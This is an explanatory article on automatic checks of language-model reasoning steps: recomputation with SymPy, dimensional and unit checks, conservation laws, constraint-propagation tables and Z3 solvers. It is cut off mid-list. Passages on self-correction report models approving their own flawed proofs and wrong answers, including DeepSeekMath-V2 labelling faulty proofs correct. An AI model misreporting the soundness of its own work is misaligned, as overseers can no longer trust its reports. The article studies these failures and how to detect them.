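# Automatic checks that refute steps in language model reasoning: units, constraints and recomputation

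## Reasoning steps and the verdicts a check can give

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually works through a hard question in writing before it answers. Researchers call the written work from question to answer a chain of thought or a trace. A trace consists of steps, which are single claims such as an equation, a deduction or a computed value. Ordinary software can test some of these claims. For example, a few lines of code can redo a multiplication, and a program that tracks physical units can catch an attempt to add metres to seconds. A check is a program that tests a step and returns a verdict without using the model. The verdict is "refuted" if the test found a conflict, "passed" if it ran and found none, and "unchecked" if it could not run.

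The boundary between reasoning steps is a convention that varies between studies. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which produced the best-known collection of human judgements on individual steps, trained the model to put each step on its own line. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) splits traces at line breaks. A checker that looks for equations may use smaller units and treat a = b = c as two claims. The same paragraph of working can therefore count as one step in one study and three in another, so error rates "per step" may not be comparable between studies.

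### Right answers with wrong steps

Most grading of language models looks only at the final answer. This takes little effort, but it accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on hard physics questions. They took 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection built to be difficult for current systems, and had three leading models write solutions in numbered steps, 237 solutions in all. For each solution, they recorded whether the answer was right and the first step, if any, where the model committed to a false claim about the problem, the physics or its own earlier reasoning. They did not count abandoned approaches or omitted proofs as errors.

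Of the 154 traces with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. Most of these errors did little harm because the model repaired them, made them in a side remark, or got a number slightly wrong where the conclusion did not depend on it. The error undermined the argument itself in only two traces. In one, the question was whether a resonance frequency rises or falls when a player puts a mute on a violin's bridge. The model argued that the *amplitude* falls and answered "down", which was right by luck, because the added mass lowers the frequency too.

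The figure is much higher in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), where 50–69% of correct answers rested on flawed reasoning, depending on the model. That study used far weaker models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and counted reasoning as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on the study's own scale. These two differences probably explain much of the gap between 16% and 69%.

Specialists and AI models often disagree about where a trace first goes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists annotate most of the traces, while two AI models separately debated all of them. When both sides named a faulty step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time. The list of wrong steps used to score a check is therefore a little uncertain.

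### The four stages of a check

Suppose a trace contains the line "60 km/h for 2 h gives 100 km". A check must first extract this claim from the surrounding text. It must then translate the claim into something a program can evaluate, here 60 × 2 = 100, using the rule that distance is speed times time. Next it runs the test by computing 60 × 2, which gives 120. Since 120 is not 100, it returns the verdict that the step is refuted.

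In a working system, most of the difficulty comes before the calculation, as the checker in *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) illustrates. It reads a model's mathematics while the model is still writing and uses text patterns to find each completed equation. It then discards anything that looks like a definition, with a bare symbol on one side. It also discards equations whose two sides contain different symbols, because an equation like x² + 2x + 1 = 0 usually states a condition to solve and doesn't claim that the two sides are always equal. The remaining equations go to SymPy, a computer algebra system, which evaluates and transforms mathematical expressions. If an equation has no variables, the program compares the two values. If it has variables, the program substitutes sampled numbers on both sides and compares the results within a small tolerance. The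 check returns one of four results: holds, fails, not evaluable, or timeout. "Holds" means the step passed, "fails" means it was refuted, and the other two leave it unchecked. A check takes about 22–25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

An extractor that looks for equations would find nothing to test in the line about the car, because the claim is in prose. The step is wrong, but it would go unchecked unless an earlier stage turned the sentence into a formula.

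Which test runs matters just as much. A unit check ignores the numbers and follows only the units: kilometres per hour, multiplied by hours, gives kilometres. The line says kilometres, so it passes. The same false step is refuted by one test and passed by another, and neither program has malfunctioned. ("Unit" here means physical units. Programmers use "unit test" for a small program that runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected one. That is a form of execution, and it has more in common with recomputing the distance than with comparing kilometres to hours.)

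### What follows from a refutation, and from a pass

In a refutation, the step, the premises it relies on and the translation together imply a result that the test shows to be false. At least one of these must therefore be wrong, but the refutation does not show which.

If the car problem had mentioned a 20-minute stop, the car would have been moving for only an hour and forty minutes, and 100 km would be correct. The check would then have refuted a correct step because the translation left out the stop. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own checker, which tests each equation without using the problem text and so can reject claims that hold under the problem's assumptions. For example, 2√(x²) = 2x is true when x is a length, but the checker will find it false if it samples x = −3. A system that acts on such false refutations may throw away good work.

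A pass is less conclusive than a refutation. "60 km/h for 2 h gives 120 km" passes recomputation even if the problem said three hours. A test that checks only whether an equation balances will miss misreadings, wrong strategies and mistaken premises. A pass may not even prove the equation, because two expressions can agree at a few sampled numbers without being equal everywhere. In trials, the SymPy checker found a violation in only 22–72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, so many wrong traces contained no false equation that it could catch.

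A pass can still be evidence that a step is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the check passes wrong steps, which can be counted.

### Precision, recall and coverage

Say a trace has 100 steps, of which 10 are wrong. The check runs on 60 of the steps, including 6 of the wrong ones. It refutes 5 of those 6 and 1 correct step.

| Verdict | Wrong steps | Correct steps | All steps |
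|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Passed | 1 | 53 | 54 |
| Unchecked | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of steps that the check refutes or passes, here 60 out of 100. Precision is the share of refuted steps that are wrong, here 5 out of 6. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the check refutes. It is 5 out of 6 (83%) among the steps on which the check ran, but 5 out of 10 (50%) among all steps, because the check did not run on four of the wrong steps. Reporting only the first recall figure makes the check look considerably better than it is.

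In the table, a checked step has odds of 54 to 6, or 9 to 1, of being correct before the test. After a pass, the odds are 53 to 1, roughly six times better. One in ten of the unchecked steps is still wrong.

Recall alone is easy to inflate, since a check that refuted every step would have perfect recall. Real figures tend to be worse than the invented ones above. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, a language model reading correct answers flagged 15 steps as wrong, and experts agreed with 7 of the flags, a precision of 0.47. The model and an arithmetic check together found 36% of the flawed steps in that study, with a precision of 0.70.

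### Judges and learned scorers

The flags in that last example came from a model judge, which is a language model that reads someone else's working and assesses it. People also use the word "verifier" for a process reward model, a model trained on labelled steps to give each new step a score. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the score as the probability that the step is correct. It notes that some researchers use the term for a different quantity, the probability that the trace so far will end in a correct answer. The two probabilities can differ, as in the violin question.

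The labels used to train such models are expensive. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, people marked about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. The trained model's output is still a prediction, whereas *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes its own program-based test as "checked rather than predicted".

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports how well several scorers predict whether a step is correct. Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps but caught only 31% of wrong ones. The paper attributes this partly to the training data, because 73% of the labelled steps in the *Let's Verify* collection are correct, which biases a model trained on them towards accepting steps. GenPRM-7B, by contrast, caught 74% of wrong steps but accepted only 52% of correct ones.

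Judges vary even more. Yeadon and colleagues gave their physics traces, without the right answers, to eight models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of the traces that contained an error and only 4% of the clean ones. DeepSeek's V4 Flash flagged 97% of the faulty traces but also 92% of the clean ones.

In another experiment from the same study, the researchers took traces with a wrong final answer and told seven of the judges that this answer was known to be correct. Their rate of flagging was 66 percentage points lower than that of judges who saw the true answer, and 39 points lower than that of judges who saw no answer, even though the traces were the same. Unlike these judges, a program that multiplies 60 by 2 gets 120 regardless of which final answer is labeled correct.

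Judges, however, cover more than programs do. They can read prose and notice that a solution answers the wrong question, while such passages often contain nothing a program can run.

### Models rereading their own work

A model that can judge reasoning steps could judge its own, without a separate checker. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-4 on grade-school word problems in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model answered, reviewed its answer and then answered again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the known answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, found no earlier work in which models had successfully corrected themselves on general tasks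 using feedback they were prompted to give on their own answers. Reliable outside feedback and large-scale retraining did help.

One explanation is that a second reading adds no information. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, found that on multiple-choice mathematics a model's revision was mostly indistinguishable from answering again. But this can't be the full explanation, because people in the same experiment also had no outside information and still improved, from 83% to 88% on average.

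Models seem to miss errors partly because the errors appear to be their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors either in a model's own reply or in the user's message. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the recovery rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of that gap, so the models were able to fix these mistakes but did not. Tests with planted errors somewhat overstate how well models catch mistakes. When Tsui moved mistakes that models had made unprompted into the user's message, the models caught only 4–11% of them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a related pattern in questions about medical images, where all six models tested accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. Shared error, in which a step and its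 check inherit the same mistake and so agree, would produce this pattern.

By 2026 the evidence is more mixed than the title of the 2023 paper suggests. Newer models constantly reread their work without being asked. In the traces that Long and colleagues examined, about 85–95% of these rechecks confirmed the earlier result, which is partly to be expected because most steps are right. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found average gains on every benchmark they tried. The largest gains came on logic puzzles with explicit conditions, where self-review removed about 66% of the errors and turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On other benchmarks, that share reached 13.25%. Self-review probably helped most on the puzzles because the model can go down the list of conditions and check whether each one holds, which is the closest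 rereading comes to running a program.

Training also helps. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their proof-writing model tended to label its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then rewarded the model for assessing itself accurately, and its proofs improved over successive rounds of self-review.

Small models without such training still benefit when a different model checks their answers. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had models of 4 to 12 billion parameters produce four answers to each problem, then had a checker choose among them. When the checker was the same small model, accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower than with a simple majority vote. When it was a larger, independent model given the same instructions, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 5.9 points. On the word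 problems, a verdict of "sound" multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by 1.6 when the small model judged its own work, and by 47.5 when the independent model judged it.

In one case the small model repeated the relevant condition word for word, that a girl earns $4 for each mowing *after* the first four, and then accepted a solution that included pay for every mowing. Recomputing the product would not have caught this error either, because the multiplication was correct but wrongly included the first four mowings.

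## Checks on units, dimensions and physical limits

A physical quantity has a unit as well as a number, and a program can check the unit without knowing the right answer. If a step is supposed to compute an energy but its formula produces kilogram-metres per second, the step is wrong regardless of the number.

### The algebra of dimensions

The dimension of a quantity is its physical kind, such as length or energy. Metres and feet are different units of the same dimension, length. Dimensions in mechanics are products of powers of mass, length and time, so a program can store each one as a list of three exponents. Heat and electricity need further entries for temperature and current.

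| Quantity | Mass | Length | Time | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 | 1 | −1 | m/s |
| Momentum | 1 | 1 | −1 | kg·m/s |
| Force | 1 | 1 | −2 | newton |
| Energy | 1 | 2 | −2 | joule |
| Torque | 1 | 2 | −2 | newton-metre |

Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, dividing subtracts them, and squaring doubles them. A formula may add, subtract or equate two quantities only if all their exponents match. Baig and Gillani (2026), in *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations*, use these rules in a program that searches for physical laws, and also require the argument of a sine to be dimensionless. The argument of an exponential must be dimensionless too, because the exponential equals the sum 1 + x + x²/2 and so on. If x were a length, this sum would add a number, a length and an area.

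Suppose a problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s. The answer must have the dimensions of energy, whose exponents for mass, length and time are (1, 2, −2). If a trace multiplies mass by speed, the exponents are (1, 0, 0) plus (0, 1, −1), which gives (1, 1, −1). These are the exponents of momentum, so the check refutes the step. If the trace uses mv² instead, the exponents are (1, 2, −2) and the step passes, with a value of 18 J. The correct formula is ½mv², which gives 9 J, but the check can't detect the missing ½ because that factor has no dimensions.

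Redoing the calculation in other units shows why. In grams and centimetres, mv² is 2,000 × 300², or 180 million g·cm²/s², which is again 18 J. The formula is wrong by the same factor in every system of units. But mv gives 6 in kilograms and metres and 600,000 in grams and centimetres. Read as energies, these are 6 J and 0.06 J. A result that depends on the choice of units cannot be right, and a dimensional check detects this dependence. Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, proves a general version for a small programming language. If a program obeys the unit rules, names no particular unit and makes no conversions, then changing the size of any unit changes the output exactly as its units imply.

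### Errors that leave the dimensions unchanged

A dimensional check misses any error that leaves the dimensions unchanged. The largest group of such errors is wrong numerical factors, such as a missing ½, a stray π or a wrong sign (a factor of −1). For example, v = u − at has the same dimensions as v = u + at. Angles are also dimensionless, so the check accepts the sine of 30 whether the program treats 30 as degrees (0.5) or radians (−0.99).

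A dimensional check also can't detect a swap between two quantities of the same dimension. If a trace uses the final speed where the initial speed belongs, or one object's mass in place of another's, the dimensions of the expression stay the same.

Some physically different quantities have the same dimensions. Torque is force times distance from a pivot, and energy is force times distance moved in the direction of the force. A 10 N push at the end of a 0.5 m wrench exerts a torque of 5 newton-metres. Turning the wrench through a quarter circle takes about 7.9 J of work, which is the torque times the angle, π/2. A dimensional check would still accept a trace that wrongly gives the work as 5 J.

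The number of wrong formulas that pass a dimensional check grows with the number of quantities in the problem. If the only quantities are a mass m and a speed v, mv² is the only combination with the dimensions of energy, up to a numerical factor. If the problem also includes a height h and gravity g, then v²/(gh) is dimensionless, and multiplying mv² by any function of it still gives an energy. The Buckingham Pi theorem states that the number of independent dimensionless combinations equals the number of quantities minus the number of independent dimensions among them. Cheng, Zhang and He (2026), in *AI Buckingham*, work through the flow in a magnetohydrodynamic generator, which draws electric power from a conducting fluid moving through a magnetic field. The problem has six quantities and four independent dimensions, which leaves two dimensionless combinations. The simulation data showed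 that the magnetic field had almost no effect on the fluid's average speed, which dimensional analysis alone could not have established.

In Baig and Gillani's search across 133 physical systems, rules on dimensions and symmetry together removed an average of 71.3% of candidate formulas before any comparison with data. This gives a rough idea of how selective such rules are, but a language model's wrong formula probably passes more often than a random candidate, since it tends to resemble the right one.

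Mistakes classified as unit errors are also a small share of the mistakes models make in hard physics. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CMPhysBench*, gave 18 models 520 problems about the physics of solids and liquids, up to advanced graduate level, and used GPT-4o to sort the mistakes into eight categories. Unit or dimensional errors made up less than 2% of mistakes. Misuse of a concept or physical model ranged from under 35% for the stronger systems to 66.5% for GPT-4o. A dimensional check can still refute some of these conceptual mistakes, such as using mv for kinetic energy, so it can probably catch more than 2% of all mistakes.

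### Units and conversion factors

A check that compares only dimensions will accept 3 metres plus 3 feet as 6 metres. An error of this type led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. Ground software reported the thrusters' impulse in pound-seconds instead of the specified newton-seconds. Both units are a force multiplied by a time, so the dimensions agree, but the numbers differ by a factor of about 4.4.

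Tracking exact units catches more errors. Allen's language does not allow metres to be added to feet until the programmer writes a conversion, and it checks the conversion factors against one another. Suppose someone declares that a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 metres and a yard is 0.9 metres. Converting yards to metres through feet gives 0.9144, so the three declarations cannot all be true. A wrong factor that conflicts with no other declaration would pass this test. Human programmers regularly make mistakes with units. Allen cites a survey that found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems, and also cites a weather model that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶.

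Language models are poor at noticing a wrong unit conversion once it is in their working. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted errors in reasoning traces and had models continue from them. Wrong unit conversions lowered accuracy by about 9% on average. Models often stopped to recheck planted arithmetic errors, but more often continued from conversion errors without comment. GPT-4o mini, for instance, accepted a planted value, converted it again and reported 9,600 seconds as its answer. Many of the questions did not specify a unit for the answer, so the 9% may include some answers that were right in another unit. A conversion is among the easiest steps for a program to test, since the program can look up the factor in a table.

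### Typed steps and deliberately wrong ones

The blind spots above come from testing a unit without knowing which formula the step was meant to apply. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by having the model write each step as a structured record instead of prose. Each record contains an operation from a fixed library, such as "calculate kinetic energy", references to the inputs, and the resulting value and unit. The inputs must be quantities given in the problem or results of earlier steps. A small language model extracts the given quantities beforehand and gets all of them right for 95.2% of problems. For the rest, the step and its check share an error because both start from the same misread problem.

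A program, which Zi and colleagues call the symbolic verifier, then tests the record in three ways:

- It confirms that the record has the right format and that the inputs are of the right type.
- It runs the named operation itself and requires the stated value to agree to within one part in 100,000.
- It confirms through Pint, a Python library for physical units, that the stated unit matches the computed one. Pint treats joules and kg·m²/s² as the same.

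Naming the operation closes one of the gaps. If a model selects "calculate kinetic energy" for the 2 kg object and writes 18 J, the program computes 9 J and refutes the step. The program misses this error if the model builds mv² out of plain multiplications, because nothing identifies the result as a kinetic energy. The numerical tolerance is also tight enough that the check would refute a step that writes √2 as 1.414, an error of about 15 parts in 100,000.

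Zi and colleagues use the same kinetic energy problem to show an error that the verifier still misses. The model selects "calculate momentum", uses the right mass and speed, and records 6 kg·m/s. The operation exists, the product is correct and the unit is right for a momentum. The verifier passes the step because it checks the unit against the chosen operation, not against the energy that the problem requires. Also checking the unit of the final answer would refute this step, but it would not catch the right formula used with the wrong speed.

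The system uses a process reward model for errors that the verifier cannot detect. To create the training data, GPT-5.2 takes a correct step and proposes such an error. It either replaces the formula with another from the same field or replaces an input with a different quantity in the same unit, such as using the final velocity instead of the initial one. A program then recomputes the value and unit so that the altered step is consistent. Zi and colleagues made 140,000 of these steps and trained the reward model to rank them below 140,000 correct ones. When the system solves a problem, the verifier first discards every candidate step that it refutes, and the reward model ranks the rest.

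They tested the combination on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which a system must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a system cannot score well by accepting or rejecting everything.

| Source of the problems | Scorer alone | Verifier and scorer |
|---|---|---|
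| GSM8K (grade school) | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| MATH (competitions) | 73.7 | 77.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 60.2 | 67.3 |
| Average | 68.8 | 74.2 |

(The paper's prose gives slightly different numbers for the last two collections; these are from its table of results.)

The verifier adds 5.4 points to this scorer. The strongest competing model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 73.5 without a verifier, only 0.7 points behind the full system. Because ProcessBench contains mathematics, where few quantities have units, most of the gain must come from rerunning the operations. On physics and chemistry questions, where units matter more, adding the verifier improved results by 3.6% on average. Zi and colleagues attribute this improvement to catching faulty conversions and checking intermediate values, but they don't separate the two effects.

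They also compared the system with a model that writes ordinary Python code, on 100 competition problems that take more than four steps. In 21.0% of these, Python ran flawed reasoning to the end without raising an error. The typed system failed silently in this way in 5.0%. Accuracy was 67% for Python and 78% for the typed system. If every silent failure ended in a wrong answer, then 12 of Python's 33 wrong answers came with some warning, compared with 17 of the typed system's 22. That helps anyone who has to decide which answers to trust. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unit checking, because the typed system also used the trained scorer to steer it away from bad steps.

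Zi and colleagues define coverage as the share of steps in reference solutions that the library can express, which is 94.2%. When the system ran, the verifier left 4.2% of operations unchecked in algebra and calculus, but 38.5% in geometry, where a step is often an observation about a figure.

### When the unit label is wrong

Every check of this type depends on each number having the right unit. In *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, Perrier (2025) had GPT-5 solve grade-school word problems as small programs in which every number has a label such as "usd" or "count". Addition and subtraction require identical labels. In one problem, Joseph spent $500 in May and $60 less in June, and GPT-5 had to find the total. It labelled the 500 as dollars and the 60 as a count, so the program marked 500 − 60 = 440 as invalid. Only one of the two operations had consistent units, so the solution failed the stricter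 of two acceptance rules.

Perrier presents this as a success for unit checking, arguing that the solution subtracts a count from an amount of money. But the problem gives the 60 in dollars, so the subtraction and the final answer of $940 were both right. The error was in the label. The check correctly found a fault in the record, but this is still a false refutation caused by the translation.

The rules themselves can also reject correct steps and accept wrong ones. Perrier's system forbids dividing by dollars, so it would refute the step that finds how many $3 tickets one can buy with $12. That step is valid in the ordinary algebra of exponents, where dollars divided by dollars give a pure number. The system also uses the unit "count" for everything that one can count. Another of Perrier's examples has a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 loose ones. A solution that added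 the 6 clusters to the 67 fruit would pass the unit rule because both are counts.

Of the solutions that the strict rule accepted, 91.6% had the right answer, compared with 87.2% under a relaxed rule that ignores units. But switching from the relaxed rule to the strict one removed 40 correct solutions along with 32 wrong ones. The strict rule also tightens other requirements, so units do not account for all of those losses.

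Reading quantities from ordinary prose is harder still. Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, tested this on 1,500 pairs of a sentence from a scientific paper and a one-sentence summary of it. In one example, the source gives a drug concentration as 12 nM (nanomolar, based on the number of molecules), while the summary gives it as 12 mg/mL (based on their mass). Comparing summaries with their sources tests copying rather than reasoning, but any check on a written trace has to find and interpret quantities in the same way.

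Zhang's rule-based program, the UnitGraph verifier, extracts the quantities, compares their dimensions using Pint, and then looks for values that differ by a factor of ten or more. It uses word lists to help find reversed comparisons and unsupported claims. Zhang scored each system by macro-F1, which here combines precision and recall for each of five labels (correct and four types of error) and averages the results. The rules scored 0.537. An encoder, a small language model trained on examples of the task, scored 0.899, and the best large model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.973 without training on the task. Even on wrong units, which the dimension check targets, the rules scored 0.620, compared with 0.923 for the encoder.

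Zhang also converted the quantities in correct summaries to equivalent units, for example 95 °C to 368.15 K. The encoder accepted only 36.5% of these summaries and usually treated the rest as errors of scale. The rules accepted just 48.1%, even though the conversion is exact, presumably because they failed to find the quantities or match them between the two sentences. After Zhang used the conversion rules to generate more training data for the encoder, it accepted 98.2% of the converted summaries.

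### Limits on values

Some values are physically impossible, such as a temperature below zero kelvin or a heat engine efficiency above 100%. A single comparison is enough to refute such a value, whatever calculation produced it. The system in *Infinite Problem Generator* (2026) writes physics problems for training and discards any whose solution has a mass or time that is not positive, or a friction coefficient outside the range from 0 to 1.

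Some of these limits are stricter than others. A mass cannot be negative in ordinary mechanics, but an upper limit of 1 on friction coefficients is only a rule of thumb. Rubber on a dry surface can exceed it, so enforcing it will sometimes refute a correct step. Other limits depend on what the quantity measures. A heat pump that uses 1 kW of electricity can deliver 3 kW of heat because it moves heat from outdoors. A check that treated this ratio of 3 as an efficiency, which cannot exceed 1, would wrongly refute it. Similarly, a negative time may be correct because it refers to a moment before the clock started.

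Tighter limits catch more errors, but applying them requires more information. Under the Carnot limit, an engine working between 500 K and 300 K can convert at most 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of its heat into work. Suppose a trace uses the same temperatures in Celsius, 227 °C and 27 °C, and computes 1 − 27/227, or 88%. The step passes a dimensional check, because the ratio of two temperatures is a pure number, and it passes a check that efficiency is below 100%. Only a check that applies the Carnot limit with the temperatures in kelvin will refute it.

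In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026) lower the score of an engineering solution for faults such as negative absolute temperatures, invalid units and broken conservation laws. They use a model judge to detect these faults, although one line of code could catch a negative absolute temperature.

### Conservation laws and redundant quantities

A conservation law states that some total, such as energy or momentum, is the same before and after an event. It can catch a missing factor of ½ in the kinetic energy, which a dimension check cannot detect. If a constant force of 4.5 N pushes the 2 kg object from rest over 2 m without friction, it does 9 J of work, and the object ends up moving at 3 m/s. A trace that gives the kinetic energy as 18 J violates conservation of energy, because the object cannot gain more energy than the work done on it. This check succeeds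 because the work gives an independent value for the kinetic energy. In an elastic collision, where the total kinetic energy stays the same, a trace that uses mv² for every object still passes, because both sides of the equation double.

The check also has to apply the right law. Suppose a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s hits a stationary 1 kg object and sticks to it. Momentum is 6 kg·m/s before and after, so the pair moves at 2 m/s. Kinetic energy falls from 9 J to 6 J because the collision turns 3 J into heat and deformation. A program that required kinetic energy to stay constant would refute this correct solution.

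Choosing the laws by hand for every problem takes a lot of work. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) uses a shared library of general laws taken from reference solutions, which the system fills in with the details of each problem. Under the instructions for writing these checkers, each test should cover one local relation rather than replay the whole standard solution, which leaves room for a valid solution by another route. The instructions also allow differences of 1–2% for rounding, a tolerance around a thousand times looser than the one Zi and colleagues use. A looser tolerance avoids rejecting correct steps with rounded numbers, but it also lets small numerical errors pass.

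Electric circuits offer many such relations, because a few laws tie the quantities together. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) describes tests for circuit measurements that a language model has made up. At each moment, the resistance should equal the voltage divided by the current, within the error of real instruments. Three formulas for the power, VI, I²R and V²/R, should give the same result, and the energy the circuit gives off should match the energy supplied. With 12 V, 2 A and 6 Ω, all three formulas give 24 W. If the data list 5 Ω instead, the formulas give 24, 20 and 28.8 W. At least one of the voltage, current and resistance must then be wrong, even though each value is plausible alone and has the right unit.

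Checks of this type are much coarser when a trace describes events in words. *World Models in Words* (2026) examines models that answer physics questions about images and state how the scene will change. Its rules test whether the predicted change agrees with the direction of the effect. For example, an object slowed by friction must end up slower. The rules also flag an answer more than 100 times larger or smaller than the value in the predicted scene, so an error by a factor of fifty would pass. A broader combination of verifiers reported 6.8 times as many errors as the rules alone, with lower precision.

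Testing relations one at a time also does not show whether they can all hold at once. *Infinite Problem Generator* acknowledges that inconsistencies can remain in problems with five or more interacting formulas. A mass of 2 kg, a net force of 4.5 N and an acceleration of 3 m/s² each satisfy every limit, but no object can have all three at the same time. The paper proposes giving all the conditions to a solver such as Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formal constraints can be true together.

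## Checks against stated constraints and premises

Most problems come with facts that a correct solution must respect, such as the clues of a puzzle or the eligibility rules for a benefit. A program can check each step of a trace against these facts if they are written in a formal language. Suppose Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cal. These premises entail that Ann is taller than Cal, which means it must be true if they are. They contradict the claim that Cal is taller than Ann. They neither entail nor contradict the claim that Ann is taller than Dev, because they don't mention Dev.

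A check refutes a step only if it shows that the step contradicts the stated premises or constraints. A claim that is consistent with the premises but does not follow from them may be true, but the premises do not justify it. Published systems do not always distinguish these cases. Some accept a claim because nothing contradicts it, and others reject a claim because they could not prove it.

### Eliminating options in a table

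The simplest constraints to check are those of logic puzzles in which each person has a different job, drink or pet. Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SymStep*, had a language model solve such puzzles one claim at a time, while a program compared every claim with a table of the remaining options. One of the puzzles has three people, Adam, Beth and Chris. Each has a different drink (tea, coffee or water) and a different job (doctor, teacher or engineer). There are five clues:

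1. Adam drinks tea.
2. The doctor drinks coffee.
3. Beth is not the engineer.
4. Chris is not the doctor.
5. Adam is not the teacher.

At the start, every drink and every job is open to every person. When the model submits "Adam drinks tea", the program checks that tea is still in Adam's cell, then removes coffee and water from it and tea from Beth's and Chris's cells. Whenever a removal leaves a single option in a cell, the program fixes that option and removes it from everyone else, which can fix further cells. Computer scientists call this chain of eliminations constraint propagation. The program refutes any claim that names an option it has already removed or that leaves a cell empty.

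Adam drinks tea and the doctor drinks coffee, so the model can next claim that Adam is not the doctor. It then enters clues 4 and 5. Adam now has only "engineer" left. The program removes "engineer" from the other two people, which leaves Chris with "teacher", and removing "teacher" from Beth leaves her with "doctor". After four claims, the table is:

| Person | Drink | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | tea | engineer |
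| Beth | coffee or water | doctor |
| Chris | coffee or water | teacher |

If the model now claimed that Adam was the teacher, the program would refute it, because "engineer" is the only job in Adam's cell. Usmanova and colleagues show a trace in which a model without the program worked out that Adam was the engineer but then listed him as the teacher in its answer.

Only Beth's and Chris's drinks are undecided. Beth is the doctor, so she must have the coffee. But suppose the model makes up the claim that Chris drinks coffee. Coffee is still an option in Chris's cell, so the program accepts the claim and gives Beth the water. Every cell now has one option, so the program reports the puzzle as solved even though Beth has the wrong drink.

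The program misses this error because, under the published rules, the table never receives the clues and contains only what follows from the model's claims so far. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the program guarantees that a claim is consistent with earlier claims, not that it follows from the clues. Even so, its message to the model describes an accepted claim as a "correct deduction".

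A program given all the clues could refute every false claim about someone's drink or job, because each puzzle has exactly one solution. But someone would first have to translate the clues correctly, and the program could then solve the puzzle without the model.

### Hints and refutations

With checking alone, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, solved 12 of 14 puzzles. It solved all 14 when, after each accepted claim, the program also named the undecided cell with the fewest options and listed them. The 95% confidence intervals for the two solve rates (60–96% and 79–100%) overlap widely.

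A smaller experiment suggests that the hints helped more than the refutations. On six puzzles with three runs each, the model solved 13 of 18 attempts (72%) with checking alone and all 18 with hints alone. There was almost nothing to refute, because the model repeated itself rather than contradicting itself when it failed with checking alone, and it never made a contradictory claim in the runs with hints.

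Even in the runs with hints alone, the program kept updating the table in the background, so the model still benefited from the program's eliminations. Some hints may also have revealed too much. In a sample transcript of another puzzle, one hint lists a cat as the only possible pet for Alice, who lives in the red house. That follows from a clue that the person in the red house has a cat, but not from the table as the published rules describe it.

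Hints did not help on every test. Of six scheduling puzzles, the model solved five with checking alone and four with checking and hints, apparently because the hints led it away from a natural order of working. Both samples are small, so one puzzle changes the score by 7 percentage points on the main test and 17 on the scheduling test.

The comparison with unaided reasoning is even less certain, because the parser used to extract answers may have missed some of Haiku's. Haiku reportedly solved none of the 14 puzzles when it reasoned step by step without the program. It also solved none of 35 puzzles from another collection, some of which involve only two houses. Yet it answered all 15 questions correctly, without written reasoning, on a set taken from law school admission tests. Usmanova and colleagues had tuned the parser to Haiku's format, and they attribute a larger model's scores of zero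 to the parser failing to extract that model's answers.

### Testing a step with a solver

A table of options works only when each person gets one value and no two people share it. A solver such as Z3 accepts more general formulas, including inequalities and rules of the form "everyone who meets these conditions qualifies". It searches for values that make all the formulas true at once. The program tests whether the premises contradict a claim by adding the claim to the premises. If no such values exist, the premises and the claim cannot all be true. The program tests whether the premises entail the claim by adding the claim's *negation* to the premises instead. If no such values exist, the claim cannot be false while the premises are true.

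Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, apply both tests to reasoning about law, biomedicine and made-up rules. Their system handles each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula.
2. Z3 tests whether the statements accepted so far contradict it.
3. If they do not, Z3 tests whether they entail it.
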